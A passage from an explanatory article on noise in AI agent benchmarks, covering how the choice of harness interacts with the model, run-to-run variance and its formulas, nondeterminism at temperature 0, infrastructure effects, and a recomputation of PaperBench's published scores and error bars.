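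### Equal for all models, but not neutral

Claude Code did not help every model as much as it helped Opus 4.5. These are the leaderboard's results before any manual correction:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 19 of 45 (42%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | +16 tasks |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20 (44%) | 28 (62%) | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 15 (33%) | 21 (47%) | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) | −4 |

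The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. The older Opus 4.1 scores higher than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but far lower in Claude Code. The better model also differed between PaperBench's two harnesses. Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others.

The evidence for an interaction between model and harness is stronger than the evidence that Claude Code made Opus 4.1 worse. Chance could easily produce a drop of four tasks, but the changes for the two Opus models differ by 20 tasks, about three times the largest standard deviation that chance could give. This somewhat overstates the evidence because, of the four models, these two have the most different changes. The Sonnet comparisons are less clean because their CORE-Agent scores come from a high reasoning setting, while the leaderboard lists no setting for Claude Code.

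The leaderboard team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have held the stronger model back. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the leaderboard's data, note that a company can train a model inside its own harness and adapt the harness to the model. They say they cannot establish from their data that this has happened.

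### One harness or the best one?

The argument for a common harness is that comparisons are hard to interpret without one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that when the team began its leaderboard, only two of its nine benchmarks had been run with the same harness on four or more of its chosen models. The team assumed that models and harnesses were loosely coupled, so one harness could serve every model. After the Opus 4.5 result, it began considering harnesses suited to particular models.

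Critics argue that testing every model in the same harness misses real progress. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this criticism of METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. It describes METR's harness as "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and credits those two coding agents with much of the recent improvement in what AI can do. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither outperformed METR's default harnesses in tests with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

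The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people read the same score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the deployed agent. In its example, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. To predict everyday performance, Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing every model in the harness that people will actually use. To find a model's maximum ability, which is the relevant measure for a safety threshold, they suggest taking its best result from several harnesses.

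Taking the best result also favours lucky scores, especially for a model tested with more harnesses than its rivals. One remedy is to choose the harness on some tasks and measure the score on others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did this with seven harnesses, keeping tasks that shared a grading template on the same side of the split. In each of 20 repetitions, choosing a harness for each model produced more full-credit results than choosing one harness for all models, so lucky selection alone does not explain the advantage.

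To find out which model is better in general, researchers need to run the same models in several harnesses. More tasks cannot substitute for this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, their formula for ranking models becomes

reliability = M / (M + I / h)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, and h is the number of harnesses. If M is 4 and I is 2, one harness gives a reliability of at most 0.67, however many tasks it runs. Three harnesses raise the limit to 0.86.

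Across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding any number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

Surprisingly, model rankings were most similar across harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, where agreement was 0.85 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95), compared with 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. This is compatible with the Opus results. The data cover 34 model configurations, including very weak ones, so the broad order can be similar across harnesses while the order of the top models differs. Few of those models ran in Claude Code. Agreement also measures only the order of the models, so a harness that raised every score equally would not reduce it.

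### CORE-Bench after the scores stopped rising

On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best agent scored 100% and the next four 97.4%, too close together to rank. Nadgir and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful for studying other differences between agents, including the effect of the harness. They ran three models in three harnesses each:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
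|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32 of 39 (82%) | 32 (82%) | 35 (90%), Claude Code |
| Opus 4.6 | 39 (100%) | 32 (82%) | 36 (92%), Claude Code |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 (51%) | 33 (85%) | 37 (95%), Codex CLI |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's 17-task gap between CORE-Agent and Codex CLI is too large to plausibly be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's advantage had shrunk to three tasks. The tasks and grading had changed since December, so the smaller gap does not show that either harness had improved.

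In the logs, the harness appears to affect the result by changing how agents work. GPT-5.4 used a vision model to read answers from graphs in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading graphs this way worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Agents that fixed a specific fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code. The gap was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it isn't simply due to agents rewriting code on harder tasks. Agents fixed the original code in this way 82% of the time in Codex CLI, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

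However, these comparisons change more than the harness. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other harnesses had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, including one in which Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer but not yet reported it. The longer limit could therefore explain Opus 4.6's higher score in CORE-Agent. Reasoning settings also differed between some harnesses.

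Accuracy can also differ between versions of the same harness. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. A baseline described only as "GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI" could therefore refer to either result.

Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models five more times each in Codex CLI to study reliability. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in whether they solved a task and in how much text they processed. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds 97% of the time has little room to vary. GPT-5.1 ran in the older version of the harness and the other four models ran in the newer one, so the comparison between models is less certain.

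The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. It fell when commands had failed during a run, even though those failures did not predict the final result. Users therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide which results need checking.

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but it solved 12 tasks in only one of the two harnesses. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. They also calculate that choosing the best of the three harnesses for each task would give Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. But the comparison includes only one run of each model in each harness. Two runs in the same harness would also differ on some tasks, and choosing the best of three such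 runs for each task would also raise the score. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the harness.

### A controlled experiment on GAIA

Jason Starace, an independent researcher and not the Starace of PaperBench, ran every pairing of model and harness more than once. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), he tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. He planned three attempts at each question with each pairing, or 6,255 runs in total, and registered his predictions in advance.

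In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner–actor–rater harness, it plays three roles, one of which checks the answer. In the planner–executor harness, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out. The results on the harder questions, leaving out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's software interface, were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
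|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Jason Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for more capable models, but Opus had the largest gap. The gap was 28 points when runs with the software fault were excluded and 14 points when they were counted as failures. Excluding those runs could inflate the two planning harnesses' scores if the fault mostly occurred on difficult questions, while counting them as failures lowers the scores because of a fault the harnesses didn't cause.

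ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so its results do not isolate the effect of the harness's method of working. The two planning harnesses had identical tools. Opus's scores on these two differed by only about one point, but Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. The headline gap of 28 points therefore disappears in this fairer comparison, but the effect of the harness still depends on the model.

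### Why some studies find small effects

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzes a large collection of agent benchmarks and reaches a different conclusion. Its best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its best and worst harnesses by 0.087, about a fifth as much. But its statistical model gives each harness a single effect that applies to every language model. If a harness raises one model's score by 20 points and lowers another's by 20, its estimated effect is zero. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of options, and Hardy and colleagues count nine models but only four harnesses in this dataset.

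After adjusting for the cost of each run, Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's scores than models did. Stronger models often cost more, so this adjustment probably removed some of the difference between models. Their result is about performance at a given price, unlike the Harbor result, which is about scores alone.

The choice of harness also matters. METR found no advantage in using Claude Code or Codex over the harnesses it already used for frontier models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team compared specialised harnesses with one it had built to work across benchmarks. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur by chance about 15%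 of the time, but one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time.

A harness can also score low because researchers connected it poorly to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Small studies add noise to the disagreement. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing the harness's strategy moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but with only 15 customer-service tasks, that is a difference of four tasks and could be due to chance. ReAct was the worst strategy for all three models tested, which is better evidence of a real effect than the size of any one gap.

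*What Does a Harness Buy?* proposes a more direct control, which is to rerun the same model in the same harness and check whether changing the harness moves the score more than rerunning does. It found real harness effects for some models, but no harness consistently scored highest. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every harness several times, then separates the effects of the model, the harness, their interaction and the repeated runs.

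## Why identical runs give different scores, and by how much

Some of the variation between identical runs comes from how a language model produces text, and some from the computers and services around it.

### Token sampling and temperature 0

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice changes the probabilities for all later tokens.

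A lower temperature makes the choice less random, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text from run to run, because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1, but calculating 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of the additions therefore affects the answer, and a model performs a huge number of additions for every token.

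Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes the changing order mainly to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the graphics processor divides up its sums. The probabilities a user gets therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab disputes the common explanation that the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable sequence, because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

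Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model answering the same question twice at temperature 0. Where the answers first differ, the model gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, "have" gets 46.65% and "know" gets 46.64%, so the model writes "have" instead.

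To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware settings, which varied the type and number of processors and the batch size. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 AIME questions from 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, or nearly three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was about one point. Switching to 32-bit numbers reduced the model's standard deviation to zero on the AIME questions and 0.1 points on the larger set.

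Developers can remove this variation if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives the same output whatever the batch size. The software slows inference by an average of 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. LMSYS's software can also repeat the random choices made at higher temperatures.

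Repeatable output makes bugs easier to find, but it does not make a score more accurate. If an agent would normally solve a task 60% of the time, fixing all the randomness makes it either succeed on every attempt or fail on every attempt. The evaluator still has only one sample, and repeating the run no longer shows how much the result depends on chance.

### Changes in the environment

An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in 2026, measures the effect of limiting processing power and memory on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each task comes with a recommended amount of both. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness at six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. Between those two extremes, the share of tasks that failed because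 of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the range expected by chance, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost four points, so the extra resources were also helping the agent solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries, which works with generous memory, but under the strict limit the machine runs out before the model has written any of its solution.

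The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under three points unless both systems are known to have run on matching settings.

A memory limit mostly creates a lasting difference between two evaluators' scores. If the limit is so tight that a brief spike in memory use stops some runs and not others, it also makes one evaluator's scores vary from run to run. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates also changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

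Over longer periods, the software that tasks rely on changes too. Buchanan, Linderman and Re list this drift among the causes of faults in agent benchmarks in *Benchmarks as Software*. They found faults of various kinds in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, although it also repaired some tasks and removed others.

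### How two runs drift apart

A single token rarely matters by itself, but it can affect the result because an agent acts on what it writes, reads the output and then decides what to do next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this process in two attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task. The task was to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop over pages directly.

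Both attempts used Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched only the file where it assumed the class would be, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run had the right file but failed the task because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second examined more of the code, found the right place and passed.

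One pair of runs cannot prove that the wording caused the failure, since another run with the same opening might have put the code in the right place. But runs normally diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at its recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. Since a run can involve dozens of commands, even token 56 is near the beginning.

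### Sixty thousand coding runs

The Django example comes from one of the largest studies of repeated agent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and the larger Devstral-2. Each ran in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote themselves and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each pairing ran at the temperature recommended for the model and at temperature 0. That makes 12 configurations, and each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The average scores, with the standard deviation of a single benchmark run in brackets, were:

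| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

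Each configuration's best and worst benchmark runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. These gaps are about as large as expected from the standard deviations, since the highest and lowest of ten random draws are on average about three standard deviations apart. The gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare across studies.

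With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores of two identical agents, each run once on a benchmark, will differ by at least two points about a third of the time and by at least three points about one time in six. Many announced improvements are this size. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend several runs per task, and calculate how many are needed to detect gaps of various sizes.

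Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairings and unchanged in the other two. The increases could be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

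The noise is much smaller than some effects of the harness. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, a difference that would be obvious from one run of each. Repeated runs matter for the smaller gaps between adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

All the results come from one coding benchmark and from models much weaker than the best now available. Both harnesses kept the full conversation history. Many commercial agents shorten or summarise theirs, which could either increase or reduce the variation between runs.

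### The variance of a pass rate

The expected spread follows from how often the agent solves each task. Suppose it solves a particular task with probability p. Its result is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average result is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the result on one task has no influence on the others, the variances of the tasks add up. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². For one benchmark run, this gives:

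variance of the score = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, which is why an even chance on every task gave the upper limit for CORE-Bench Hard. The standard deviation is then 0.5 / √N, or 7.5 points for that benchmark's 45 tasks and 2.2 points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, every term is zero and so is the variance. An agent that averages 50% could fit either case, so its average score alone does not determine how much its score varies between runs.

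The average score sets an upper limit on the standard deviation between runs, because the variance for a given average is greatest when every task has the same probability of success. For the 12 configurations in the 60,000-run study, that limit was between 1.7 and 2.2 points. The measured standard deviations were 42% to 97% of their limits, as expected if the agents found some tasks reliably easier than others.

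In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly on short programming problems. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, so only the remaining fifth visibly contributed to the noise. A common shortcut assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. They found that this makes the error bar for repeated runs on the same problems about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

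The formula also explains why better agents are not always more consistent. An agent's results become less predictable as its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, then more predictable as it rises to 95%. In Nadgir and colleagues' repeated CORE-Bench runs, where every agent already scored near the maximum, the more accurate agents were more consistent. Princeton researchers who tested agents on other tasks found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more in which one they use.

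### Stable and unstable agents

Recent computer-use results come close to the case in which every outcome is certain. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld. With standard input and output, the model earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two in four runs, and on the other six in no run. Four runs scored 91.6% and the other scored 87.6%, a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An even chance of passing each task would have given a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

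Only two tasks changed between runs, and each failed once. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for this pattern. The measured value was higher, at 1.8 points, because both failures happened in the same run, which would happen by chance one time in five. When Aggarwal and colleagues switched to a faster system for sending screenshots and actions, five tasks varied between runs. The formula then gives 2.0 points, and the measured standard deviation was again 1.8.

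The agent's steps varied far more than its scores. On a task that involved tidying film titles in a spreadsheet, its five runs took between two and seven batches of actions. One run filled the whole column with a single formula and finished in 40 seconds, while another entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds. All five earned full credit. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce noisier scores because runs have more time to diverge, but divergence affects the score only when some of the runs fail.

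Results on *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) are much less stable. The benchmark gives agents 106 office tasks, most of them taking more than 100 steps, in real business software and awards partial credit for each requirement met. On a task that involved processing an employee's expense claim in three applications, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three successive attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. On another task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0.

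Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before every run, so leftovers from earlier attempts cannot explain the differences. They attribute the differences to early decisions that are hard to reverse. An agent that spends 50 steps struggling with an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to finish the task.

Such large swings on single tasks partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score. Qwen's three results on the expense claim have a standard deviation of 0.38. If all 106 tasks varied that much, independently of one another, the overall score would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The true figure is probably lower, because Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem. With the same variation per task, a 20-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

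Partial credit can make scores steadier, because an agent that narrowly fails a task loses only part of the credit. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models on particle-physics software, running each model five times. On the 28 main tasks, the number of passes had an average standard deviation of 0.94, or 3.4 points, while the average score with partial credit had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. The agents evidently did similar amounts of the work each time but sometimes fell just short of a pass.

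Repeated runs also show which tasks cause the variation in scores. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 in every run and failed one in every run, so all the variation in passes came from the other 16. A developer can look at those 16 to see where the agent is unreliable.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how far an agent's results depend on the task rather than on luck:

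ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

For pass-or-fail tasks, the within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. The ICC is 1 for an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, and 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated the ICC for two benchmarks, using up to 64 attempts at each question. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across two models with web search and three levels of difficulty:

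| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues follow a convention from medical research in calling values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The programming problems in Zhou and colleagues' study had values from 0.59 to 0.95.

A low ICC does not necessarily mean that the benchmark score is noisy. It is a ratio, so it also falls when tasks are similar in difficulty. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard deviation of one benchmark run is roughly

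√[(1 − ICC) × m(1 − m) / N]

where m is the average score. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% and GPT-5 averaged 44.2%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 points for GPT-5, so the model with the "poor" ICC has the steadier score. It fails nearly every question, which leaves little room for variation.

A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy without a rise in the ICC, although Mustahsan and colleagues argue otherwise. GPT-5's lead of 37.6 points is about five times the standard deviation of the gap between two single runs, so it would be convincing regardless of the ICC. The ICC is more useful when two agents have similar scores and a user wants to know which one behaves more predictably on a given task.

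### When scores vary more than the formula allows

The variance formula assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. If the model's server is slow for an hour, many tasks in the same benchmark run may time out together, and the scores will vary more than the formula predicts (overdispersion).

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a possible example of a shared influence on the tasks in a run. In 23 runs of the same configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require agents to use external tools, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the task results were independent, the true standard deviation at that average would be at most 4.7 points. Even at that limit, chance would produce a measured value of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. But the true value would reach the limit only if all 95 tasks were equally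 hard for the agent, which is unlikely, so a shared influence is a more plausible explanation than chance.

The benchmark's grading also varies, because a language model writes new marking criteria for each run and then applies them. This makes individual verdicts less certain, but it can move the score past the limit only if the grader is lenient or strict across many tasks at once.

Researchers can measure a grader's noise by having it grade the same work repeatedly. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports this test for two models. Running the agents three times gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, and regrading fixed recordings of their work three times gave 1.0 and 0.8. These figures are rough because they come from only three repeats, but they suggest that the grader can add about as much noise as the agent.

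Statistical models of how often agents succeed provide further evidence. The simplest model sets the probability of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and treats each attempt as an independent draw. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a model that also allows for extra variation fitted results much better on the AIME 2025 questions and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, reports a similar improvement in fit, about seven times its standard error.

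The extended model may fit better because something affects all the attempts in a benchmark run together, but it would also fit better if an agent were unusually good at one particular task. The agent's repeated attempts at that task would then agree more often than its general ability predicts, but the scores of complete runs would be no noisier. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to record which attempts ran together and check whether they tend to succeed or fail together.

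Adding tasks does little to reduce noise that affects all tasks in a run together. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, and changes in server conditions move its whole score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Independent chance on each task adds a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the total is √(2.2² + 2²), or 3.0 points. With 5,000 tasks, the independent part shrinks to 0.7 points, but the total is still 2.1. Repeating the benchmark averages out the shared part only if conditions differ between runs, so ten runs started together may all be too high or too low by the same amount. Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several times of day and several days.

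## PaperBench: three runs per paper and a human baseline

Starace and colleagues published the score of each PaperBench run, usually three for each of the 20 papers, so readers can recompute the published averages and error bars. The scores vary widely between runs on the same paper, and some of those error bars are too small.

### How a submission earns its score

The 20 papers were Spotlight or Oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The team excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or newly collected human data. It then approached 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help. The benchmark therefore covers research that is practical to replicate and is not a random sample of the field.

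An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from one of its authors. It must write a code repository with a script that regenerates the paper's results. In the main experiments, it had up to 12 hours and one GPU. The evaluators then copied the repository to a fresh machine and ran the script, so that the grader could tell real results from numbers the agent had typed into a file.

Each paper has a rubric, written with the author's help, that divides the replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. The agent doesn't see the rubric. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements at the ends of their branches, each graded pass or fail. These are of three types: code development, execution and result match. For a paper on what language models forget during training, for example, one code development requirement is that the agent has written code to generate a model's predictions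 on a particular dataset. An execution requirement is that a version of the paper's forecasting method has run on every listed setting. A result match requirement is that removing one component makes the forecasts worse, as the paper reports.

Every part of the tree has a weight, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it. Suppose a rubric has two main branches with weights of 3 and 1, and the heavier branch contains two equally weighted requirements. Meeting one of them earns ¾ × ½, or 37.5% of the total. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's replication score, and the benchmark score is the unweighted average of the 20 papers' scores.

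Agents earned most of their points for writing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest scorer in the main experiment, met 35.4% of the code-development requirements by weight, 1.8% of the execution requirements and 0.7% of the result-match requirements. A replication score of 20% therefore does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of a paper's findings. Agents' submitted scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours.

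### The language-model judge

Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the repository is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten. It then scores the requirement 0 or 1.

To test the judge, the team compared its verdicts with their own hand grading of attempts at five papers. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. The judge scored higher when checking results (0.94) than when checking whether code was correct (0.72), where agents earned most of their points.

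The judge was wrong on about 17% of the requirements in this test, but scores are not necessarily off by 17 points. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements everywhere, even a worthless submission would score about 17%. GPT-4o averaged only 4.1%, so the judge must make fewer such mistakes on weak submissions. Independent mistakes also largely cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but mistakes with a shared cause do not. For instance, if the judge leaves an important file out of its top ten, it could wrongly fail every requirement that depends on that file.

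The judge can also give different verdicts on the same submission, and the published scores do not separate this noise from variation in the agent's work.

### Recomputing the headline score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headline score in BasicAgent, PaperBench's main harness, is 21.0 ± 0.8%. Across all papers, the first runs average 18.2%, the second runs 21.7% and the third runs 19.6%. The mean of these three averages is 19.8%, 1.2 percentage points below the headline score. Starace and colleagues do not explain the difference.

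The ± 0.8 is a standard error whose formula divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by three, the number of passes. The usual division by two gives ± 1.0. The run tables use the same formula for single papers. With only three runs, it makes every error bar 18% too small.

The table compares the published scores with the recomputed ones for the two strongest models, each in two harnesses:

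| Model and harness | Three passes (%) | Mean | Published score | Recomputed standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 18.2, 21.7, 19.6 | 19.8 | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 15.0, 11.5, 13.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 17.1, 16.9, 14.4 | 16.2 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 26.3, 24.4, 22.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 1.1 |

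The choice of formula does not explain the other three published errors. The ± 0.1 and ± 0.7 match the errors calculated from the first two passes alone, so the published calculation may have left out the third pass. Neither the choice of formula nor leaving out the third pass explains the ± 0.3.

Three passes give only a rough estimate of the standard error. Measuring the spread of the three runs on each paper and pooling across all 20 papers gives a steadier estimate, about 0.9 points for each of the four configurations. A single pass would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, similar to the median in the 60,000-run coding study, even though PaperBench has 20 tasks instead of 500. Partial credit helps keep the standard deviation this low.

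Missing runs can also change a ranking. One of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 60 runs failed because of an infrastructure fault. Its published score of 3.2% matches the average of its first two passes, excluding the third. In the third pass, Gemini averaged 7.2% on the 19 papers with completed runs. Averaging all the available runs for each paper raises its score to about 4.5%, which moves it ahead of GPT-4o.

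### Large swings on single papers

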